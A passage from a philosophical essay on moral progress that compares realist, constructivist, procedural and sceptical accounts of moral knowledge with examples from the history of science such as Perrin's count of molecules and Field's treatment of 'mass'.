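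That reply has some force, but if moral truths begin when people gain access to them, they should end when people lose it. A regime that burned enough books and closed enough schools could then abolish the right to free expression rather than merely violate it. Nagel can partly answer this objection, because he requires only that people *could* appreciate a reason. He thinks that truths people today are too stubborn or dishonest to recognise may already apply to them. But a thorough enough regime would take away even the ability to appreciate the reason. Setiya's description avoids this problem, so it seems better unless there is an independent argument that reasons require access.

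Cottingham raises a broader objection, that Nagel's account of moral truth comes close to mere assertion. Nagel says that nothing makes moral truths true and that they are just true in themselves. The objection is especially awkward for him because he thinks history determines which reasons people can appreciate. A different history might have made different opinions seem obvious, so he needs some way to distinguish a reason that has become accessible from an opinion that has become popular. He sensibly recommends humility about present convictions, but this doesn't tell us which ones to be humble about.

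### What the concept of sexual harassment changed

According to Setiya, Nagel finds conflicts over concepts in current debates, including those about sexual harassment. The phrase "sexual harassment" came into general use only in the 1970s. A typist in 1960 might have a manager who comments on her figure, rubs her shoulders as he passes, and hints that her job would be safer if she had dinner with him. She can call the comments flirting or bad manners, the touching "taking liberties", and the hint a threat. She knows that she dreads going to work, but may not know that these acts are parts of a single wrong, or that the woman in the next office is suffering it too. If she complains, she is complaining about a rude man, and the firm can tell her to laugh it off.

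Once she has the concept, she can see that in each of the acts the manager is making her put up with unwanted sexual attention as a condition of doing her job. She can also see that her employer is involved, since it gave him his power over her. Researchers can ask how common the problem is, which they could hardly do while respondents had no name for it. People can recognise cases that nobody had in mind at first, such as a male nurse harassed by a female supervisor. A doctor gains something similar when she learns to see thirst, weight loss and sugar in the urine as signs of diabetes. On Dellsén's account of progress as growing understanding, both gains are clear advances.

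Moody-Adams could say that people already had the concepts of coercion and unfairness, and that the new phrase helped them apply both. This fits the manager's threat very well but his comments less well. To see why remarks that might be harmless at a dance are wrong in an office, one needs the idea that women are at work on the same terms as men. Many people in 1960 did not think of women's work that way.

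But it would be strange to say that such comments only became wrong some time after 1960. That would mean the remarks did not wrong the typist but would have wronged her daughter twenty years later, even if both felt the same dread. Nagel could answer that the typist's resentment shows the relevant reasons were already within reach, so this case is like slavery. That is plausible, but it means the new concept changed what people could know and prove, not what was true. How much to blame the manager is a separate question. He knew when he was making a threat, but he may sincerely have thought the comments were jokes.

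Setiya adds that people can resist moral progress by refusing to learn the concepts it requires, as someone might insist that "harassment" is only a new word for flirting. He also suspects that some useful concepts are still missing, for example in population ethics, which compares possible futures containing different numbers of people. The field's best-developed models imply that trillions of mediocre lives would be better than billions of blissful ones. Setiya finds this dystopian and concludes that the field needs better concepts. He may be right, but anyone who dislikes an argument's conclusion could say the same. The concept of harassment proved useful because it explained much that people had already experienced, whereas nobody has yet produced the concept Setiya wants.

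Moody-Adams and Nagel therefore keep much of the comparison with science. Both accept that people can be wrong about morality, that reasoning can correct them, and that a new concept can help them notice what they had missed. But Moody-Adams gives up the idea of a single scale for ranking whole societies, and Nagel the assumption that every moral truth held before anyone could have found it.

### Morality as a remedy

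In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher traces morality to small bands of people living about 50,000 years ago. Someone would take too much of the meat, a fight would follow, and the band would spend hours making peace. Eventually, people began to agree on rules and train themselves to follow them. Kitcher thinks morality began as a remedy for such altruism failures, and that people have been repairing it ever since because each solution tends to produce new problems.

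On this account, progress means getting away from problems, and nobody needs to know where it will end. Sodoma sees this as a strength. She groups Kitcher with two other philosophers who assign morality a function. David Wong thinks it coordinates people and orders each person's conflicting inclinations, and David Velleman thinks shared ways of life let people make sense of one another. On all three views, two societies can both improve without becoming more alike. Sodoma points out that European thinkers who expected progress to lead everyone to the same place tended to assume that Europe was already nearest to it, and that this thinking was entangled with colonialism. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, also remarks that a single best outcome is hard to reconcile with the variety of human societies.

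Kitcher also explains moral truth in terms of progress. On his view, a moral claim is true if people reach it by progressive steps and go on accepting it as they make further progress. Most realists would put truth first and say that abolishing slavery was progress because slavery was wrong. Kitcher expects that everyone will keep a core of moral claims, but that different traditions will answer other moral questions differently.

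Critics doubt that the function he describes is the right one. Buchanan and Powell object that people have come to recognise the moral standing of infants, severely disabled people and animals, although excluding them need not disrupt cooperation. Sauer suggests, as a partial answer, that people love their disabled relatives and will campaign for them. But this answer hardly applies to animals, or to a disabled child whom nobody loves. The philosopher Catherine Wilson, whom Sauer also quotes, objects instead that assigning people rigidly to social roles may hold a society together very well, as foot-binding may have helped to do.

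### Who decides what is a problem

All these criticisms lead back to the question of whose problems count, which already looks like a moral question. Under an ancient rule that Kitcher discusses, a man whose daughter had been raped was allowed to rape the rapist's daughter. Later codes punished the rapist instead. Everyone agrees that this was progress, but Sauer asks what problem it solved, apart from the older rule being wrong. The natural answer is that the old rule made an innocent girl suffer, but that was a serious problem even if the men who enforced the rule didn't think so.

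Saying what counts as a solution is just as difficult. Roth, who also defends progress as problem-solving, considers the example of forced sterilisation as a way to end teenage pregnancy. She replies that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. This seems right, but it brings back the moral judgements that defenders of a problem-solving account might have hoped to avoid. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) gives a grimmer example against Rahel Jaeggi, who understands progress as a learning process through which societies respond to crises. At the Wannsee Conference in 1942, Nazi officials used what they had learned to work out how best to murder millions of people. Sauer adds that progress may involve no new solution. When governments recognised same-sex marriages, for example, they gave more people access to an arrangement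 that already worked.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher proposes that people should decide what is a problem through a discussion that includes everyone the matter might affect. The participants have the best available information and treat one another as equals and with sympathy. Someone begins by asking for relief from a situation. If the others agree that the matter is urgent, they suggest remedies and try them out. A solution is justified when everyone affected would accept it, and the change counts as progress if it would survive all further discussions of the same kind. The Wannsee conference did not meet the requirement to include everyone affected, because the victims had no say.

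No society has ever held such a discussion in full, so Kitcher is mostly talking about what people *would* agree to. He thinks someone making a decision alone should try to imagine the conversation. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* stresses that participants must be open to others' needs and feelings as well as exchange arguments. Kitcher suspects that early humans who discussed their band's troubles together came closer to this than almost anyone has in the last ten thousand years.

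Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, adapts terms from Rawls to distinguish two roles the discussion can play. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure, because the defendant either did it or didn't, and a good trial usually, but not always, gets the answer right. A fair lottery is a pure procedure, since only the fairness of the draw entitles the winner to the prize. Lane reads Kitcher as a pure proceduralist. On this reading, a change is progress because people would reach it, and keep it, through discussions of the right kind, and the participants are not trying to find out which change would be progress.

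So it matters why the discussion should have these rules and not others. Slaveholders, for example, would hardly have agreed among themselves to treat slaves as equals. Kitcher answers that we can learn the rules from history, much as philosophers of science learn about scientific method by studying successful science. He sees an imperfect version of the same conversation in the abolition of slavery, the feminist movements and the movements for gay rights. He keeps the part of the comparison with science in which people improve their methods by examining past successes, then use the better methods to go further. But he no longer holds that there is an independent subject matter the methods are supposed to get right.

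But Kitcher has to decide which episodes were successes before he can learn from them. Someone who regards feminism as a disaster would study different episodes and draw different rules from them. Scientists also start from examples they take to be successful, but they have a check that Kitcher lacks, since an engineer who distrusts a physicist's theory can build the bridge and see whether it stands. Lane adds that the great moral reforms may have had no common method, which would leave Kitcher with nothing to extract from them.

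Another difficulty arises when the people who suffer do not object. Kitcher discusses societies in which women accept that certain lives are not for them, and sympathetic men conclude that all is well. He calls this "false consciousness" and says that societies should review such restrictions from time to time even if nobody complains. Lane asks what entitles Kitcher to say this. Kitcher cannot say that the women fail to see a moral fact, since he does not think there are independent moral facts. Nor is it enough that men taught them to think this way, because a belief with a bad origin might still survive a free and well-informed discussion. Lane concludes that Kitcher must either accept that there is no duty to reform where nobody complains, or appeal to some standard outside the discussion, which would make the discussion more like a trial.

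Lane thinks there are good reasons to give up the duty, because people almost always learn that something is morally amiss from somebody else, and it is hard to see how they could find out alone. We may lose less by giving it up than we would expect. Even with foot-binding, a five-year-old who screams when her mother tightens the bandages is complaining, and Kitcher's rules require the adults to take her seriously, although mothers who had been through it themselves expected their daughters to accept it. Better information would also help, because parents might object to binding once they learned that girls elsewhere had no trouble marrying with natural feet. The hardest cases are those in which even well-informed victims are content, and it is less obvious that outsiders should call these problems.

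Lane's other criticism is harder to answer. Kitcher's early humans wanted, for prudent reasons, to avoid the unpleasantness of constant quarrels, but people who opposed slavery thought they were doing more than making life go smoothly. If morality serves only to reduce conflict, they were mistaken about what they were doing, and Kitcher has explained moral progress away. Kitcher replies that if moral authority is anything real, it must come from the function that morality serves in human life. But explaining why people need rules does not show that slavery was wrong and not merely troublesome. Lane remains hopeful and suggests that shared practices may create moral facts, as they create money and marriages. However, slaveholding was also a shared practice, so defenders of this idea still have to say which practices can make something right.

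### Progress without moral facts

Wilson also doesn't appeal to independent moral facts, but she doesn't rely on a procedure. She starts from mistakes about one's own interests. People overeat or send furious letters because they don't know enough about the consequences or because a strong feeling overcomes them, and they regret it later. She thinks people make moral mistakes for similar reasons, because they don't know how their actions affect others or don't care enough. Moral knowledge therefore grows as people learn more facts, including what other people's lives are like, and as their concern extends further.

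Wilson judges a proposed action from the position of the person who would suffer most from it, asking whether it would be reasonable for that person to accept it. She also pays attention to petitions, strikes and mutinies, in which people say that others have wronged them. (Elizabeth Anderson has studied social movements as a way for societies to correct their moral errors.) On this basis, Wilson is willing to say that she *knows* slavery and torture are wrong. She isn't willing to say the same about late second-trimester abortion or eating meat, and she doubts that every moral question has one correct answer.

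She rejects the comparison between moral theories and astronomy. A good astronomical theory predicts where the planets will appear, but a moral theory that predicted all of Wilson's verdicts would only show that someone had understood Wilson's opinions. She therefore treats utilitarianism, Kantianism and virtue theory as different ways of drawing attention to the burdens an action imposes on others, rather than as rival descriptions of moral reality.

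In earlier work from 2010 that Sauer quotes, Wilson compares moral claims to scientific conjectures that people have ratified after long testing. Once people have ratified the claim that Roman fathers had no right to kill their newborns, they can say that it was always true, just as they say that the earth always went round the sun. Nagel would presumably ask first whether the Romans could have appreciated the reasons for the claim. Sauer thinks Wilson is not entitled to the comparison. We are confident that oxygen explained fire before anyone had heard of oxygen, because it was already there. Wilson can point to the dead infants, but a sceptic can accept that they died and still deny that killing them was wrong.

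Sauer's own case against moral facts targets an argument that many people find natural: there has been moral progress, progress requires moral facts, and so there are moral facts. He notes that "requires" can mean two things. Moral facts may have caused the progress, as Luco thinks. Or they may be needed only to make sense of calling it progress, as the laws of logic help make sense of good reasoning without causing anyone to think. Sauer concentrates on the second claim, which is weaker and so harder to refute.

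The best evidence for moral facts might be that societies have come to agree. Michael Huemer argues that over roughly the last three centuries, societies have moved towards equality and away from violence, too quickly for biological evolution to explain. He thinks that less biased people saw the moral truth first and gradually influenced the rest. Sauer replies that people have long been able to reason, so Huemer has not explained why the change came when it did. Sauer prefers an explanation from cultural evolution. Without mentioning moral facts, Joseph Henrich argues that the medieval church's marriage rules broke up large kin networks, which eventually made people more willing to cooperate with strangers.

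Sauer also denies that there was much disagreement to overcome. A study of records from 60 societies found that people judged certain kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives and returning favours, to be morally good in 99.9% of cases. A survey of 25,863 adults in 44 countries found that they recognised the same basic values but ranked them differently. Sauer even counts this agreement against realism, because where there are objective facts to discover, as in physics, he expects a few experts to disagree with nearly everyone else.

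This evidence shows less than he claims. Slaveholders also helped their relatives and returned favours. The change that needs explaining is mostly about *who* is owed help and fair treatment, and people can share a list of values while disagreeing completely about that. Sauer could say that such disputes rest on false beliefs about the excluded group, for instance that slaves were less intelligent. Some do, but de Tocqueville's French grandmother did not need a false belief about villagers to approve of hanging them. A realist also need not expect most people to be wrong, since people agree about obvious facts too, such as that they get hungry.

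Sauer still has to explain how he recognises progress if there are no moral facts. He says he uses ordinary moral judgements. Infant mortality has fallen from about 40% to nearly zero, and this is an improvement because it is bad when children die. He sees no need for a neutral procedure to establish this. He therefore accepts the main objection to problem-solving accounts, which is that what counts as a problem is a moral question, and he is willing to answer that question.

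Sauer knows that some readers will ask how he can trust his answers, since he would probably have seen the point of foot-binding if he had been born in imperial China. He regards this as no more troubling than the familiar worry that we might all be brains in vats. However, a chemist who would have believed in 1750 in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, can describe the experiments that changed people's minds. Sauer can describe what binding did to girls' feet, but he has to rely on another moral judgement to show that giving it up was an improvement.

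## The view that morals change but moral knowledge does not grow

Sceptics about moral knowledge accept that families gave up foot-binding and that almost everyone now condemns it, but they doubt that anyone learned anything in the process. On their view, moral opinion changes much as manners do, and people call the latest changes progress because they grew up with the results.

### A checkpoint that ethics lacks

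Sauer can only point to another moral judgement, whereas a chemist who gave up phlogiston could point to experiments. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought this contrast held throughout ethics. *On the Nature of Moral Values* (Quine, 1978) argues that scientists can check a prediction against events that happen regardless of their theory, but that people can judge an act only by moral standards. If a theory predicts an eclipse on Tuesday and none occurs, something in the theory has to change, but a moral code that permits foot-binding makes no prediction that could fail in this way.

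Ethics has no sentence like "It's raining", on which all competent speakers who are present will give the same verdict. Someone who sees a man carry a screaming child out of a playground may think, "That's wrong." Her friend sees the same thing but doesn't object, because she knows that the man is the child's father and that it is bedtime. As Feleppa explains in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, Quine held that without moral observation sentences of this kind, disputes between moral theories have no empirical check, which makes ethics "methodologically infirm". This worry about what could correct moral judgements differs from Harman's question about what explains them.

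Moral reformers have no check like the one that discredited Blondlot's N-rays. Other French scientists soon reported seeing the rays too. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. The rays were still reported, and belief in them soon collapsed.

The philosopher Morton White replied that feelings of obligation can test moral principles as the senses test scientific theories. Ruth's principle about promises required her to walk past an injured cyclist, but she felt that she had to stop, so the principle failed the test. But people learn their feelings and their principles from the same parents and teachers, so the feelings are a poor check on the principles. The French grandmother who approved of hanging villagers apparently felt nothing that conflicted with her approval. The dispute continues,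 and *Quine on Ethics* (Alican, 2021) defends Quine's thesis against White, Moody-Adams and others.

### Different ways of life

If moral opinion has no outside check, we might expect it to vary from place to place, and it does. In 1977 the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie used this variation to argue against moral facts. He knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they are guessing from too little evidence. That seems a poor explanation of why one society permits several wives and another only one. Mackie thought people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) quotes his conclusion that moral differences reflect "adherence to and participation in different ways of life".

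Hassan suggests that biologists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about which experiment would settle the matter. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to sympathy, but they have no shared view of how much any of these proves. (The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has a similar complaint about moral method.)

A belief can come from a way of life and still be knowledge. Fishermen know about tides because of how they live. Mackie's argument depends on the further claim that a way of life would produce its moral beliefs whether or not they were true. This is plausible for a planter who approved of slavery, but much less plausible for someone who turned against it in a country that was growing rich from it. Mackie answered that reformers usually extend rules they already accept, because consistency seems to require it. Moody-Adams could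 describe the abolitionists in almost the same words, but she would add that they came to understand something better, while Mackie would say only that their attitudes became more consistent.

### What full agreement would show

The argument from variation would lose its force if the variation disappeared. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams offers a sceptical argument that would still apply. He allows that all human beings might one day agree about ethics, but his argument concerns the best explanation of that agreement. When scientists converge on an answer, the explanation can be that the answer represents how things are, and that how things are guided them to it. Williams thinks that agreement on general ethical questions could never be explained this way.

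Other explanations are easy to think of. Hassan describes an experiment from 1936 in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first but converged when they had to describe it to a group. He also mentions the tax that non-Muslims under Islamic rule had to pay from the seventh century onwards. It gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and their descendants came to hold that outlook sincerely.

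Hassan does not claim that all moral agreement arose in such ways, but he concludes that realists need a detailed history showing that good arguments brought it about. He also thinks that fear of dissent is unlikely to explain agreement in science, because scientists want to make discoveries. That seems to underestimate conformity among scientists, some of whom thought they saw N-rays because their colleagues did. The difference from morality is that someone like Wood could expose the scientists' mistake.

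Williams goes further and says that no history could show that how things are guides moral agreement. To defend this, he has to explain what "how things are" means. Philosophers such as Richard Rorty thought the phrase explained nothing. If it means the world as we already describe it, including stars and grass, then saying that grass affects our beliefs about grass only repeats those beliefs. If it means the world apart from any description, nobody can say anything about it.

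Williams proposes to pick out the beliefs that depend least on a particular point of view. Human beings call grass green because of the eyes they have, and intelligent creatures with different eyes might have no idea of green. But those creatures could still discover mass and electric charge. Williams's "absolute conception" of the world contains only what any competent investigators could arrive at, however different from us. It should also help explain how creatures like us could come to have both that conception and more local ones, such as our picture of a coloured world.

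Williams argues that a comparison with colour does not help the realist. We can know that grass is green although green is not part of the absolute conception. A scientific account of colour vision leaves our trust in it intact, because it shows how seeing colours helps us find our way around the physical world. An account of how a society's moral ideas help its members get around does not have the same effect, because any orderly society's ideas do that for its own members. People who begin to doubt those ideas want to know whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others, which is another ethical question.

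Williams allows that people might agree about which kind of life is best for human beings if human nature were definite enough. Boyd's cluster of human goods looks like an attempt to find such a basis for agreement. Williams thinks the project makes sense but will probably fail, because human needs are compatible with many different ways of life. Every society restricts killing and lying, but in different ways, and Aristotle's list of virtues differs a good deal from any that people would draw up now. Boyd could accept much of this, since he expects borderline cases and his view doesn't require a single best life. But it does require human goods to support one another, and Williams doubts that the various forms of human excellence fit together harmoniously.

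### Putnam's doubts

Hilary Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, denies that science offers any such description. He begins with colour. On one account, a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours. That relation between the surface and light does not involve people. The boundaries of "green" are vague, but so are those of "one second", and nobody infers from this that events do not take time.

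Putnam's main objection concerns the requirement that the absolute conception should help to explain itself. Physics could in principle predict the sounds a physicist makes, but it could not explain that those sounds are about electrons, since "about" is not a term of physics, and neither are "true" and "justified". Williams therefore says that the absolute conception helps to explain these things "to us", though not necessarily to other investigators. Putnam thinks this concedes his point, because if we need our own local ideas to say that physics describes the world, the claim that physics is absolute also belongs to our local point of view.

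This is a serious problem for the absolute conception, but less serious for the contrast between science and ethics. We can say that physicists came to agree about electrons partly because there are electrons, without claiming that physics could explain what it is for a word to be about something. The sceptic can then ask for a comparable explanation in ethics, which Sturgeon and Boyd think they can give.

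Putnam also argues that facts and values are too entangled for anyone to be objective about one and not the other. The Aztecs sacrificed people partly because they believed that the gods would otherwise be angry. Williams holds that we can call that belief false, but that the question of whether so distant a way of life was wrong does not really arise. Putnam asks why we may reject the belief but not the practice that rested on it. That is a good question about the Aztecs, but the Romans killed captives in the arena largely because crowds enjoyed watching, not because of a similar false belief that science could correct.

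### Whether reflection destroys knowledge

Williams still thinks people have moral knowledge. He finds it in "thick" concepts such as *coward*, *brutality* and *gratitude*, which both describe someone and give people a reason to act. He imagines a society whose members use such concepts without ever asking whether they should. Putnam gives the example of an elder who says that a woman named Matilda is not chaste. If the elder learns that the man seen leaving her house was her brother, he takes it back. Because his opinion responds to the facts, it can be knowledge.

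An outsider who would never call anyone "unchaste" can still admit that the elder spoke the truth. Williams compares this to school slang that only pupils may use. If a pupil says that Robertson is "at Weeds", the pupils' name for a building, a visitor can agree that this is true without using the word himself.

If the villagers start to ask whether women should have to live by this standard, they may stop thinking in terms of chastity altogether, and then nobody in the village can know that Matilda is chaste. Williams thinks that no similar knowledge replaces what they have lost, because general questions about how to live do not have answers that people can know. He concludes that "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge", and that people in the less reflective past had more moral knowledge. If so, moral knowledge may have been shrinking during the centuries in which science grew.

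The conclusion depends on how one interprets the elder's remark. If calling Matilda unchaste implies that her neighbours ought to shun her, the elder is also claiming something about how people should treat women, and he may be wrong. Williams grants that on this reading the villagers probably never had the knowledge. He prefers to see their judgements as part of a way of living that implies no answer to questions they have never asked. That may be right for a village where nobody reflects, but Williams introduces such a village only as an artificial example and says that many traditional societies do question their own practices. Once a few women in the village have objected, it is hard to claim that those who shun Matilda take no view on whether they should.

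Reflection can also produce thick concepts. The term *sexual harassment* both describes a manager's conduct and gives others a reason to stop him, and people arrived at the concept by thinking critically about ordinary office life. By Williams's own standard, those who use it carefully know things that nobody could have put into words in 1960. So moral knowledge grows in some places and disappears in others. Williams gives no way to add up the gains and losses, so his claim that people in the past had more moral knowledge is hard to support.

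### From natural selection to social change

Sharon Street's 2006 argument starts from the origins of moral attitudes. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than parents who did not, and this would have been so whether or not parents have a duty to care for them. Our moral confidence seems to owe a good deal to the conditions in which our species evolved. Charles Darwin remarked that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

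Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, sets out Street's argument as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that moral truths are independent of human minds. If natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our attitudes matched them. The alternative is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because it is simpler to suppose that certain attitudes made people behave in ways that helped them reproduce, and the truth of the attitudes adds nothing to that explanation. She still thinks there are moral truths, but as a constructivist she thinks they depend on what people value.

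David Enoch, who defends independent moral truths, tries to explain how people's evolved attitudes could match those truths other than by coincidence. He says that survival is at least somewhat good and that natural selection gave people attitudes that favour it, so those attitudes will be roughly right. This assumes that survival is good, which evolved creatures would believe whether or not it was true. Enoch's defenders can reply that, similarly, nobody could show that eyesight is reliable without relying on something people have seen.

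Leffler accepts Huemer's point that moral opinion has changed too quickly for natural selection to explain, but thinks this makes things worse for realists like Huemer. If genes did not produce the recent changes, psychology and society mostly did. People copy their own group and avoid the opinions of rival groups, and they pass on falsehoods as easily as truths. Even careful reasoning may only make someone's existing values more consistent. An egoist who also admires costly gifts to charity can do this by ceasing to admire them. Enoch's answer is less help here because, although human beings share one evolutionary history, almost any moral view might become popular.

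Huemer could reply that moral truths guided these social influences through the less biased people who first saw those truths, in his view by intuition. Leffler compares this with the hypothesis that trade makes nations more peaceful by making them think better of one another. That hypothesis predicts more peace where trade increases, but Huemer's account does not predict when or where anyone will have a moral insight. It also gives no way to tell a real insight from a mistake that feels the same.

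The argument applies only to realists who think that moral facts have no effects and that people know them by intuition. As Leffler acknowledges, it does not apply to Boyd and Railton, who think that moral facts can cause things. Leffler also assumes that there has been moral progress, so the argument cannot support a sceptic who doubts that too.

Even against its intended target, the argument relies heavily on a definition. Leffler calls an influence "contingent" if it doesn't reliably connect people's beliefs with such moral truths, and claims that contingent influences have largely shaped our attitudes. Huemer will say that some moral reasoning is not contingent in this sense, but he still needs to explain which.

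### Whether science is in the same position

Many philosophers suspect that these arguments would count against science too. Physicists also think with brains that natural selection produced, and they learn their methods from teachers. No experiment shows that people ought to prefer simpler theories or to believe what the evidence supports. A sceptic who distrusts every standard he cannot test independently will also have to distrust the standards of science and those he uses in his own argument.

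Logic is an even closer comparison. Some mathematicians reject the principle that every statement is either true or false, and others defend it. They can't settle the dispute by observation, and anyone who argues about it has to use some logic. Yet few people conclude from this that nobody knows any logic. So neither an evolved origin nor a lasting dispute about standards is enough to show that moral beliefs are not knowledge.

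The comparison is weaker when we ask why true beliefs were useful. An ancestor who misjudged the distance of a leopard might not have lived to have children, and any explanation of why good judgement helped has to mention the leopard. The same is true of simple arithmetic. Someone who saw two wolves enter a thicket and one come out was safer if he could work out that one was still inside. By contrast, we can explain why it was useful to love one's children without saying that it was right.

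Scientists can also correct beliefs that come from upbringing and instinct. In Leffler's example, a man has learned to believe that the howling at midnight is a ghost, but he can go outside and find that it is the wind. Physicists have accepted quantum theory, although it conflicts with common sense, because its predictions turn out to be correct. Rival systems are also less of a problem in logic and mathematics than in morality. Williams points out that every consistent piece of mathematics can belong to the subject, even if it is useless. But two consistent moral outlooks may require the same person to do incompatible things.

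A sceptic cannot dismiss moral knowledge merely because moral beliefs have causes and people criticise moral standards. A better argument is that we usually explain scientific beliefs by referring to the things they are about, but our usual explanations of moral beliefs seem not to need moral facts. This argument is much stronger against realists who think moral facts have no effects than against naturalists. Naturalists say that the suffering of a girl with bound feet is part of what makes foot-binding wrong and also helped turn people against it.

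### Improvement without independent moral facts

Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, has spent much of his career arguing that one moral outlook can be better than another even if the sceptic is right that there are no moral facts for people to discover. As an expressivist, he thinks moral judgements express attitudes. He calls his position "quasi-realism" because he hopes to show that people who make such judgements can still speak of moral truth and error much as realists do.

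If Blackburn says that foot-binding was wrong even where everybody approved of it, he expresses disapproval of the practice regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. On his view, adding that this is *true* mostly repeats the claim. Leffler therefore counts quasi-realism among the views that can make sense of moral progress, unlike error theory and some early forms of expressivism.

Blackburn explains improvement by starting from faults that people already recognise, such as approving of something out of ignorance, prejudice or a failure to imagine what it is like for others. A father who approves of foot-binding, but leaves the house whenever his wife tightens the bandages, has an outlook with such a fault. If he stayed and listened, and then changed his mind, we could say that his outlook had improved. A woman who worries that she may be wrong to eat meat is worrying that she would think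 differently if she knew more or were more sympathetic. What counts as a fault is a matter of attitude, so people have to judge improvements from within the outlook they are trying to improve.

Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this leaves out a kind of error. On Blackburn's account, as Egan reads it, being mistaken means holding a belief that would not survive every change the believer would count as an improvement. The woman's belief that torture is wrong might survive every such change, in which case it cannot be mistaken. But she may think that other people have mistaken beliefs that would survive every change *they* would count as an improvement. The French grandmother, for example, might have gone on approving of the hangings however much she learned, because she did not regard her lack of concern for villagers as a fault. The woman then seems to have an unearned guarantee against deep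 moral error that she denies to the grandmother, even though the grandmother could give herself the same guarantee.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that his view does not commit him to this asymmetry. An expressivist can say he was explaining what people do when they worry about being wrong, not defining error. The woman can also worry about her idea of improvement, since she knows of people whose standards for judging their own opinions were too narrow. This makes her suitably humble, but it does not explain what she would be wrong about if her belief and standards survived every such worry. A realist can say she would have missed a moral fact, although he has no better way of finding out whether she has.

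## How science and moral reasoning reduce indeterminacy

Realists and expressivists disagree about what a moral mistake is, but both can accept that people sometimes settle moral questions that used to be open. There are at least three ways to settle an open question. One is to find a fact, as a doctor does when she X-rays a leg to look for a fracture. Another is to decide how to use a word. Two gardeners who argue about whether a tomato is a fruit can agree to speak as botanists do, without learning anything about tomatoes. A third is to change a practice, which requires people to act differently and not just use different words. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, the answer to "Which side should I drive on?" changed.

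Someone who discovers a fact learns how things already were. A decision about a word or a practice can be wise or foolish, but people can make one without learning anything. So if people settle most moral questions by decision, morality could improve without moral knowledge growing the way knowledge in physics does.

### Counting molecules

In 1900 some good chemists still doubted that atoms existed. Wilhelm Ostwald accepted that elements combine in fixed proportions, but he thought chemists could describe this without supposing that matter comes in tiny pieces. The evidence fitted both views, so the choice between them was underdetermined, but there was still a fact about whether atoms existed. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, suggests what "atom" might require: atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, each element has its own kind, and the kinds combine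 in simple whole-number ratios. If nothing had fitted this description, no decision about how to use the word would have changed that.

From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (about two grams of hydrogen gas, for instance). He mixed tiny grains of a yellow resin into water and counted them under a microscope at different heights. Gravity pulls the grains down while the water molecules knock them about, so they thin out with height, as air does on a mountain. If there are n₀ grains at the bottom and n at height h, the molecular theory predicts that

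n = n₀ e^(−Nwh/RT)

where w is the weight of one grain in water, T is the temperature and R is a constant already known from experiments on gases. Perrin could measure everything in the formula except N, so he could solve for it, and he got about 7 × 10²³.

On its own, this number would not have convinced a sceptic. But Perrin also worked out N from how far the grains wandered in a given time and from how fast they turned. He collected other people's estimates too, based on the blue of the sky, the glow of hot bodies and the helium that radium gives off. He ended up with more than a dozen values, nearly all between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The methods relied on different parts of physics, so a mistake about how air scatters light would not have spoiled a count of resin grains. Their agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules, and by 1909 Ostwald had accepted that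 molecules were real.

In 2019 the international body that governs units of measurement settled the question again, this time by definition, when it fixed Avogadro's number (N) at exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³. Nobody can now discover that N is slightly larger, because a better experiment would correct the measured mass of a mole of carbon instead. But the body did this only after separate methods of measuring N had agreed to within a few parts in a hundred million.

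### Mass and planets

Perrin's question had an answer before he found it. The philosopher Hartry Field described questions that had no answer, first in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) and again in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people said that one thing was "heavier than" another without distinguishing mass from weight, which go together almost perfectly at the surface of the earth. But suppose a rock on the moon has more mass than a rock on earth and weighs less. Field thinks there was no fact about whether the moon rock was "heavier" as people used the word in 1600, because their word "sort of stood for" each relation. A rock that has both more mass and more weight than another is determinately heavier.

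Einstein did to Newton's followers what Newton had done to everyone before him. Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass stays the same however fast it moves. In relativity no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass, m, stays the same at every speed. The quantity that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity is relativistic mass, which is

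m / √(1 − v²/c²)

for a body moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light. At 87% of the speed of light, it is about twice the rest mass. At the speed of the earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so it is no wonder that nobody noticed. Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each. It had been indeterminate for over two hundred years, and people found this out only when they had a better theory.

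Other philosophers read the history differently. Thomas Kuhn thought that Newton and Einstein were talking about different things, since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) takes Newton to have meant rest mass. On that reading, his word "mass" had a definite meaning, but he was wrong to think that the masses of a thing's parts always add up to the mass of the whole.

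*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2017) offers a useful analogy for the dispute. If coins weigh about five grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, a word can keep referring to the same thing despite a good deal of error, provided that no rival candidate is close by. "Mass" does seem to have a close rival, since each of the two quantities makes one central Newtonian principle true, and this favours Field.

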